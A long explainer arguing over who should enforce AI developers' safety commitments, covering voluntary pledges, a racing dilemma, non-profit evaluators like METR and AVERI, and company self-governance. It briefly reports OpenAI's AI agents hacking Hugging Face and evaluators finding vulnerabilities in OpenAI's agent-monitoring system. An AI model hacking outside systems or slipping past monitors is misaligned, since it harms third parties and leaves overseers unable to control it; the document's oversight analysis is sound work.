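# Who Enforces AI Safety Principles? The Case for Independent, Not-for-Profit Oversight of AI Developers

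## What AI safety principles are and what it takes to enforce them

AI safety principles are public statements about how the people who build artificial intelligence should limit the harm it can do. Researchers, companies and governments have written dozens of them since the mid-2010s, ranging from one-line ideals to a company's promise to hold back a model it cannot make safe. The most consequential ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of these are voluntary commitments, which no law requires the company to keep. The dispute is over who, if anyone, should hold a developer to its commitments when keeping them would delay a launch or lose a customer.

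### The promises so far

One of the earliest sets is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements from a conference that year, which have since drawn 5,720 signatures. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Principle 5 is that competing teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and principle 22 is that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict control. Only principle 8, on AI in the courts, mentions an authority that would check anything.

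Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI had followed with their own lists by 2019. Some were very short. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which compared 21 sets of guidelines, counted 75 words in Microsoft's. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 sets. Hagendorff reported that none discussed existential threats, although principle 21 of the Asilomar list names them explicitly.

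In July 2023 seven American companies gave the White House eight commitments, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints in full. The companies promised to red-team their major new models (have people attack them to find dangerous behaviour), with particular attention to weapons, hacking and self-copying. They also promised to guard their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who found flaws, and publish reports on what each new model could and could not do. But the commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies meant all eight to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

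The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went much further. In the copy archived by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agrees to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose those thresholds. Each company also agrees not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot bring the risk below a threshold.

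A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. METR, a research non-profit that tests models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Lawmakers have begun to base reporting requirements on these frameworks, so a voluntary document can later gain legal weight, though the company still drafts it.

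The newest promises date from late 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what President Trump published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, staff with the power to apply them, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that Trump called the deal "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In early December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the pledges are still voluntary and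 set no deadline for the auditors to finish. That same week, several of these companies also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. It is unclear whether those principles bind anyone, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

### An old complaint

Critics were objecting that AI principles are not binding before developers made most of these promises. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) counted at least 84 initiatives and found that their principles had come to resemble the classic principles of medical ethics. Medicine, however, has ways to enforce its principles. A doctor who breaks the code may face a malpractice suit or a medical board, and can lose the licence to practise. In most countries a software engineer needs no licence, and the most a professional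 association can do is expel members, who can still work. Signing a code without enforceable duties "costs developers nothing", Mittelstadt wrote, and it earns them trust.

There was some evidence behind this. In an experiment that Hagendorff describes, researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical dilemmas from software work, and showed some of them the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. Those who had seen the code answered no differently from those who hadn't. The experiment tested individuals on made-up cases, so it is weak evidence of how a company behaves. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites is more relevant. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations worked them into their culture and actively enforced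 them. This suggests that principles can work, and that enforcement is a large part of the reason they do.

Hagendorff made the harsher charge that companies publish guidelines partly to persuade legislators that no law is necessary. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and praises the developers' "self-policing", which is roughly what Hagendorff feared. But the lawmakers whom Stelling and colleagues describe drew on the companies' own frameworks to write legislation.

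The 2023 commitments met the same objection within weeks. Some called for third-party oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Griffin, who ran public policy at Mozilla, wrote in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023) that without penalties or a watchdog, the commitments amounted to a "handshake agreement".

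Hagendorff hoped that shifting the focus of ethics from rules to the character of the people who follow them would help fix the problem. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) objected that this only adds another norm, which recommends following the existing norms and has no more force than they do. The paper treats adherence to guidelines as a social dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off.

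### Why two companies break a promise they both like

A small example shows how the dilemma works. Companies A and B each have a new model nearly ready, and each can either test it for a few more months or release it early. The invented numbers below show how well each company does in each outcome.

| | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
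| A releases early | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing early. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release early and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested.

Both companies can sincerely prefer that everyone test, sign a statement saying so, and still release early, because signing does not change what each stands to gain or lose. Neither has to be malicious or confused to do this. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) makes the same point informally in explaining the Asilomar principle on corner-cutting, noting that whoever reaches a breakthrough first gets the money, prestige and market power.

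If an outside enforcer fines companies 2.5 for releasing early, then releasing early against a rival that tests brings 2.5 instead of 5, which is worse than the 3 from testing. Releasing early against a rival that also releases early brings minus 0.5, which is worse than the 1 from testing. Both companies therefore test and get 3, and the enforcer never has to collect the fine. Each company is better off with the enforcer, so a developer can ask for regulation while racing as hard as it can without contradicting itself.

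To deter early releases, the penalty has to exceed 2, the gain from releasing before a rival that waits. If the enforcer catches only half of all early releases, a penalty of 2.5 averages only 1.25 per early release, so releasing early is again the better choice; the penalty would have to exceed 4. A rule that covers only some developers can also put the careful ones at a disadvantage. If the enforcer has power over A but not over B, then A tests, B releases, and A ends up with 1.

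There are two serious objections to reading too much into this. The first is that companies face this choice more than once. If B responds to one early release by A by releasing early in every later round, A gains 2 once and loses 1 in each of those rounds. A then has no reason to release early, even without an enforcer, provided it values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. But this works only if B can see what A did and there is a later round. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first AI is so powerful that finishing first is what counts. Each team then has a reason to skimp on precautions, and more teams or more enmity between them can raise the danger.

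The other objection is that the numbers in the table are wrong. "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told reporters after signing the September accord. If Huang is right, careless releases lose customers, the 5 in the table should be less than 3, and there is nothing to enforce. That may well be true for faults that customers notice quickly, but it is much less plausible for rare disasters that harm other people, whom the table leaves out. Two companies could both be content with an early release that was terrible for everyone else. When the accord came out, Duball reports, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center complained that the race drives unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences.

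### The four parts of enforcement

Enforcing a principle requires a standard for conduct, access to the facts about that conduct, a judgement on whether it met the standard, and a consequence if it did not. Medicine has all four. The Seoul commitments are a useful test case because they are so strong on paper.

Each company sets the risk thresholds that serve as its standard, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Companies promise to be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, and to share more with governments "as appropriate". Each company also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below the threshold, and goes ahead if it is. It must explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". The text attaches no consequence to a breach. A company could therefore break its promise by moving the threshold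 or judging itself leniently, and an outsider might never find out. A later section covers whether companies have kept their promises.

The September 2026 accord adds an outside auditor, who should see some of the facts and form a view. The company still sets the standard, and there is still no penalty.

Checking a developer involves both evaluations and audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can help a novice make a weapon. In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. Neither is routine yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer conflicts of interest among the possible benefits of outside assessment. It also warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want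 to measure, which means that even an honest inspector with full access can get the answer wrong.

### External, independent, not-for-profit, public

People who want outside oversight tend to use these four words as though they came as a package. They don't.

An overseer is any body that checks a developer's conduct against a standard, whatever its legal form. It is external if it is outside the developer's organisation. It is independent if the developer does not control it and neither its income nor its staff's career prospects depend on the developer. The six companies have promised to hire external auditors, but each company will choose its own, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year is not independent.

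Not-for-profit is a legal form that bars an organisation from paying its surplus to owners. It does not determine who funds the organisation or picks its board. FINRA, which polices Wall Street's brokers, is a not-for-profit funded by those brokers. A not-for-profit also need not be external to the developer. Hagendorff's comparison lists OpenAI's 2018 charter under "non-profit", and OpenAI was writing rules for itself. Conversely, a profit-making firm could be fairly independent of developers if somebody else chose and paid it.

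A public regulator can be independent of every developer and still take orders from a minister who favors a domestic developer, so its independence from government must be checked separately. Any overseer, public or private, can also lose its independence over time through capture, the process by which it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

### Five positions

The five main proposals differ in how they assign the four parts of enforcement and in who pays. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for it under a government agency's supervision; FINRA is the usual model. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. The most familiar proposal is a government regulator. LaCasse reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill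 Gates urged Congress in December 2026 to create a standalone one for AI. The table gives a typical version of each proposal, though actual proposals often combine features of more than one.

| Position | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | Who pays | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent not-for-profit overseer | The overseer, often starting from the developers' own promises | The overseer's staff | Donors, or a fund that developers do not control | Public opinion, unless law gives the findings force |
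| Company self-government | The developer | Its board, its staff and auditors it hires; insurers | The developer | Courts through damages, insurers through premiums |
| Industry-funded regulator (SRO) | The SRO, with a government agency's approval | The SRO's staff | Member companies, through fees | The SRO, with the agency behind it |
| Licensed private verifiers (IVOs) | Government sets the goals, verifiers the detailed tests | The verifier | Usually the developer, as the verifier's client | The verifier withholds approval; government can revoke the verifier's licence |
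| Government regulator | Legislature and agency | Agency staff | Taxpayers, or a compulsory levy | The agency and the courts |

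## The case for independent not-for-profit overseers

Some people want the job of checking AI developers to go to organisations that no developer owns or pays, and that have no owners of their own to enrich. Supporters come to this idea from different directions, but the argument they share has five premises:

1. A developer's commercial interests sometimes conflict with its safety principles.
2. When they conflict, promises that no outsider can enforce give way.
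3. An inspector who lives off the company it inspects goes soft on it.
4. An outside body can learn enough about a developer's models and conduct to judge them.
5. An outside body can have enough force behind it to change what the developer does.

If all five premises are true, developers need an outside overseer that doesn't depend on their money, and such an overseer could do some good. The race between companies A and B supports the first premise, at least where the harm would fall on people other than the companies' customers. Later sections test the other four.

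The consequences depend on which premise fails. If developers keep their promises well enough without enforcement, their own boards can do the checking. If it doesn't matter who pays the inspector, the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by the end of 2026 are sufficient and much easier to arrange. If outsiders can't learn enough to judge, no external overseer will work, including a government one. If nobody can enforce an overseer's judgments, it can only comment.

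### Why not leave it to government?

Even if all five premises are true, they don't imply that overseers should be not-for-profits. A tax-funded government agency is also outside the companies and takes none of their money. So supporters of not-for-profit oversight need a further reason not to rely on government alone, and they usually give one of three.

Two reasons for using independent overseers are skill and speed. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with 48 authors, aims to avoid depending entirely on governments for technical expertise, staff and agility (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* argues that by the time legislators have responded to one generation of technology, the companies have moved on to the next (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026).

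The third argument is distrust of companies and governments. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board makes it in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The US Defense Department classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and some commentators saw this as political retaliation. Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok in the name of fighting false information and cyberbullying.

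Distrust seems the strongest of the three objections to government oversight. An agency can hire experts if its legislature lets it pay enough. The complaint about slowness is mostly about passing laws, and an existing agency with broad powers can act without a new one. But a government that buys AI for its armed forces has an interest in what developers do, and a bigger agency budget doesn't remove it. These objections aren't reasons to exclude government entirely, and most of the proposals below give it some role.

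One argument for a not-for-profit overseer is that a for-profit auditor needs customers, and the developers are the obvious ones. Brundage and colleagues would still allow both for-profit and not-for-profit auditors.

### AVERI

The institution most closely tied to this argument is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and an adviser on preparing for human-like AI, and left in October 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quotes his complaint that AI developers "kind of write their own rules."

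AVERI is a think tank that wants outside auditing of frontier developers to become effective and universal, but it expects other organisations to do most of the auditing. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes a few pilot audits meant to show that such audits are feasible. The rest of AVERI's work is on standards and tools. Its staff helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a gold one, detailed enough to specify when an auditor may see how a company trained its model and whether the auditor should work on a company laptop. One of the tools, BenchRisk, grades the quality of other people's tests. An auditor could run it on a developer's private tests and vouch for them without publishing the data.

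At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to pay 14 staff for two years. Its donors included the grant-makers Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving and the Good Forever Foundation, the non-profit Fathom, the specialist insurer AI Underwriting Company, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Brundage says no donor supplies a majority of the money.

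AVERI takes no cash from AI developers but accepts API credits, which give it free use of their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had all offered credits. The rule has a gap, because AVERI also accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. That may well be true, but employees often own shares in their companies, so it is odd for AVERI to accept their money while refusing cash from the companies themselves.

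AVERI has no power to compel developers, but its most ambitious proposal is for a body that would have some. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would write the standards, subject to final government approval, and could strip bad auditors of their accreditation. Brundage would also let it impose fines. The body could pay better than a government agency and still answer to elected officials.

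Under this plan the not-for-profit oversees the developers indirectly, through the auditors. The auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between industry and auditing would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence they justify, which a later section explains.

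### METR and the other evaluators

METR already does much of the inspecting that AVERI wants, though it didn't set out to be an overseer. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR now describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about what advanced AI can do, what risks follow, and whether precautions against them work.

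In practice the role has grown considerably. METR's *Updates* for 2026 list tests of new models before release, several reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own risks, and testimony to the US Senate. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

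METR also has far more money than AVERI. In 2024 it received about $17 million through a scheme that pools money from large donors (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, more than five times AVERI's two-year target. The donors include the Pew and Packard philanthropies, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and people from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

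METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it now also refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, previously wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers.

Other non-profits have different rules on developer funding. FAR.AI, which does AI safety research, accepts work from developers and charges them market rates where it can. In *We are committed to transparency* it promises to keep that revenue below 10 per cent of its annual total. Of the three groups, all of which call themselves independent, one refuses all money linked to developers, one accepts it from employees but not from companies, and one accepts it from companies up to a limit.

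Other groups score or monitor developers from the outside. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades each developer, and no company scored above a C+ in any edition from 2024 or 2025. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, tracks whether companies have kept the promises they made in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues scored developers' safety frameworks. These groups don't need permission, so developers can't easily shut them out, but they have to rely mostly on what developers choose to publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

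### Meta's Oversight Board

No AI evaluator can give a developer orders. The best-known private body with that power over a technology company is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Several board members now recommend it as a model for overseeing AI.

The Board rules on whether individual posts should stay up or come down, and Meta has agreed to obey these rulings. In one recent case, Meta had taken down a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, and it reversed its decision after the Board overruled it. The Board also makes recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta may reject these, but a committee of the Board tracks and publishes how Meta responds. Yoshino and Lemos report that by July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's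 count, Meta had adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

Meta chose many of the Board's first members. The Board now recruits its own and has 21. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for it. The founding member who wrote for Just Security calls this a vulnerability but says it hasn't compromised the Board's independence, though a founding member may be slow to notice if it had. Still, the Board has repeatedly overruled Meta, which counts against the premise that inspectors become lenient when the company they inspect funds them. The fear of losing the money may corrupt inspectors more than receiving it does. Yoshino and Lemos seem to think so, since they ask for funding that the company can't claw back.

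The board overseeing an AI company would have members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can't be removed without cause. It would publish the reasons for its decisions, and the company would have to respond publicly. The board would also need a standard that the company can't rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient. That could be international human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses, or promises the company made in advance.

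The Board's record is weaker evidence about AI oversight than its 200 decisions suggest. Restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, while holding back a new model for three months could cost a developer a great deal. The Board's policy recommendations are a closer comparison, but Meta may ignore them, and "in whole or in part" can include very limited compliance. When Meta retreated from content moderation in the name of free speech, the founding member publicly denounced the decision, but the Board could not stop it. The Board is good evidence that a company will give up control of small decisions and keep to that agreement for years, but nobody has yet tried this with a decision that a frontier developer would really hate to give up.

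### Boards that do not exist yet

The founding member doesn't want to rely on one such body. The Just Security proposal calls for several layers of oversight: boards with binding powers, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils", all independent of companies and governments and answerable to the public interest. An industry-wide fund could pay for them, much as American telecoms companies pay into a fund that extends internet access. The boards would choose their own members from open nominations and issue guidance on new risks before anyone was harmed. If one body were captured, the others would remain, but when the bodies disagree about a launch, a developer can cite whichever one it prefers.

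*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different problem, that any fixed standard for auditing AI goes out of date. Within about a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and then the ability to handle images, so an audit standard that suited it at its release would have been useless by the end of 2023. Fixed standards can also do damage. If a model must score below a set risk limit, and reducing the score costs money, developers will aim to land just under the limit. If the test is public, its questions can end up in the training data, which in effect trains the model for the test. Different groups also keep publishing competing standards, and nobody has the authority to retire the old ones.

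*Who Enforces AI Safety Principles?* calls for a permanent board in which developers, regulators and the public keep revising the methods together. Accounting has boards like this. The American one is a private not-for-profit, and its rules bind listed companies because the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises those rules. Compulsory fees from those companies pay for most of its work.

Manheim and colleagues would also have auditors report safety failures, even those the developer fixed before release. If auditors only point out problems for the developer to patch quietly, the audit amounts to free debugging, and the public never learns that the company was building unsafe systems. They would let auditors sign confidentiality agreements but require that the agreements be published, so readers know what auditors can't say.

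Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since the 2010s for a national algorithms safety board modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, publishes the causes and recommends changes. The NTSB can't fine an airline or ground a plane, but airlines and regulators listen because its investigations are thorough and it neither runs nor regulates the industry. The NTSB is a federal agency with the legal right to examine the wreckage, so Shneiderman's board would be independent but not a private not-for-profit.

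METR, a private organization, investigated in August 2026 after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) called METR's public report "remarkably thorough", but METR had no legal right to the evidence.

### Developers can send them home

The first big problem with private overseers is that the developer can revoke their authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has likened evaluators like METR's team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

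There are two decent replies. First, throwing out an evaluator is embarrassing, especially after the developer has publicly announced letting it in. Second, people other than governments can make audits hard to refuse. Brundage expects pressure from insurers, who could require an audit before selling a policy, and from investors and large business customers. A developer could also bind itself in advance, as Meta did.

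However, a developer that can withdraw access has leverage over an evaluator even if it doesn't pay the evaluator. METR can refuse Anthropic's money and find other donors, but it still needs Anthropic's cooperation to inspect the company. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has much the same reason to be tactful as an auditor that wants to be rehired, so the premise about soft inspectors applies to non-profits too. The obvious remedy is a legal right of entry, which a later section discusses.

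### A few donors, and free tokens

Non-profits that turn down developers' money need other donors, and in AI safety the same few often recur. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of AVERI's donors. It also gave a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. If a donor of that size withdrew because it lost interest or disliked a finding, the loss would strain the organisation's budget.

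Some of the donors have also invested in a developer. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt joined it. Tallinn is a main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences. This doesn't show that any of them has pressured an evaluator. But a rule that bars gifts from a developer's junior engineers and allows them from its early investors misses the larger risk of influence.

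Supporters can reply that donors are an improvement on audit clients because they are usually not the party under inspection. Having many donors also helps, and METR has a fairly long list. Another option is to pool philanthropic and industry money. According to *AI Safety Fund*, the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, does this for research and has raised over $10 million. A later section discusses whether pooling protects inspectors.

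Overseers also depend on developers for free use of their models. METR needed AI to read the records of the Hugging Face incident, because the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (Tokens are the chunks of text that developers count to measure use of their models.) Hall and Thompson report that the investigation used roughly $400,000 of API credits. METR also had to keep asking OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI agreed each time, but it could have greatly slowed the work by refusing.

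Requiring developers to provide this access would easily solve the problem, at least on paper. Kahn notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects developers of the riskiest models to let external evaluators test those models for free. If every qualified evaluator is entitled to free tokens, the developer can't use them as a favour.

### The same people

Critics also say that evaluators and developers belong to the same social world. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges comments that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside.

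Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the charge to the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had just published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of them developed with funding from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has paid for much of AI safety research. Some people also have ties to several organisations. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Dattani under the AI Underwriting Company, an AVERI donor. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled fund supports METR.

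Placing evaluators inside the company could make this worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Friday, and are soon criticising their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

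The usual defence is that almost nobody else could do the work. Most people who understand how frontier models are trained, including Brundage, learned it at a frontier developer or alongside people who work at one. He suggests mixed teams of AI specialists, computer security experts and people from accounting firms, perhaps with an academic. The people from accounting firms, at least, are unlikely to share the developers' views about the future of humanity.

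There is also some evidence that METR doesn't defer to AI developers. It found holes in OpenAI's monitoring system and said so publicly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a shared outlook affects an assessment earlier, when evaluators choose which questions seem worth asking.

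Pay is probably the harder problem. Barnes has written that METR must compete with "skyrocketing" salaries at AI companies to recruit staff. An evaluator who may want a job at Anthropic in two years has a reason to be agreeable now, whatever METR's rules on donations. Cooling-off periods would help, but they would also make the evaluator's job less attractive.

Some critics worry that the evaluators are too hard on the industry. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported in September that some evaluators had come under attack for their closeness to effective altruism, whose members are often unusually worried about AI catastrophe. This complaint and Bak-Coleman's could both be right, because an evaluator can be too alarmed about extinction and also too comfortable with a company that shares its alarm.

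### Nobody voted for them

Voters can't remove the board of AVERI or METR. If an overseer of this kind could stop a company from releasing a product, a few unelected people with private funding would be making decisions that affect millions. The phrase "answerable only to the public interest", from the Just Security proposal, doesn't identify anyone who could question those decisions.

The best reply is to keep the overseer's job narrow. Manheim and colleagues would have auditors establish facts, such as whether a company used copyrighted material in training or whether outsiders attacked the model before release. Lawmakers and regulators would then decide what to require. A body that only reports what happened must be competent and honest, but like a laboratory, it doesn't need a mandate from voters. Nor does it need one to hold a developer to its own promises, because the developer chose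 that standard itself.

The reply fails when the promises are too weak. Enforcing a weak promise achieves little, but an overseer that substitutes a better standard is making policy and needs some public authority behind it. This is why Brundage and colleagues want government to approve the standards of their auditor of auditors. Government approval, however, brings back some of the dependence on government that the third way was supposed to avoid.

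### Subpoenas

Small non-profits are also easy to pressure. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. During the case it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, several of which had criticised the plan. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena demanding private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring.

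OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding the company's opponents. Encode did file the brief, and an organisation that demands transparency from others can expect questions about its own funding. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill, or to know which journalists the Midas Project had spoken to. A former employee considering talking to a watchdog will notice that the company may later obtain the watchdog's notes.

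The groups that received subpoenas were campaigners and watchdogs, not evaluators working inside OpenAI, and campaigners who join a court fight take on some risk. But an overseer that published a damaging finding could face the same treatment. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith. These could protect an auditor from a developer that sues over the audit, but they would help less with a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit, where the non-profit has to pay a lawyer even though it isn't accused of anything. A large foundation or a government agency can absorb that cost, but for an organisation with a handful of staff, it can use up the money and time meant for watching the company.

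## The case for leaving it to company boards, courts and insurers

The oldest alternative to outside oversight is to let companies govern themselves, and to let customers, courts and insurers punish them if they do it badly. A developer's own directors and safety staff already have the access, money and understanding of the models that an outside overseer has to obtain. Developers argued for self-governance when they opposed SB 1047, the first major American bill on frontier AI, and California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024 partly on those grounds, according to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024).

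### Why the company might be the best judge

The people who trained a model know things about it that nobody else does, such as which training runs failed and which test results looked odd. They can rerun a worrying test the same evening, while an outsider has to work out what to ask for, request it and wait. If something looks wrong, a chief executive can cancel a launch in an afternoon, without a hearing or appeal.

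The company also has plenty to lose. Banks and hospitals won't keep paying for a model that lies to them, and a serious accident would bring lawsuits and frighten investors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. A bad enough accident could wipe out most of that value.

Outside approval takes time. If every new model had to wait three months for it, everyone who would have used the model for medical research or for fixing software would spend those months with something worse. The wait would also delay fixes, since a developer with a safer replacement for a flawed model would have to leave the flawed one running. Officials also tend to be too cautious, because the public blames them for a harmful product they approved and rarely notices a useful one they delayed.

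Another worry is that rules entrench the biggest companies. If approval cost $20 million per model, Anthropic could cover it with less than three hours' revenue, based on the $16.8 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A start-up with $40 million in annual sales would have to spend half of that. Privacy rules seem to have had a similar effect. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the European Union's privacy law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half.

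Entrenchment is a good objection to rules for everyone who builds something with AI, but a weak one to rules for frontier developers alone. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. A newcomer who can raise money on that scale can find another $20 million. The argument from delay is harder to answer, and its strength depends on how bad the accidents could be.

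All of this assumes that when safety and revenue conflict, somebody inside the company can say no to the chief executive and win.

### OpenAI's board said no and lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019 to attract capital, the non-profit's board stayed in control. The directors had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive.

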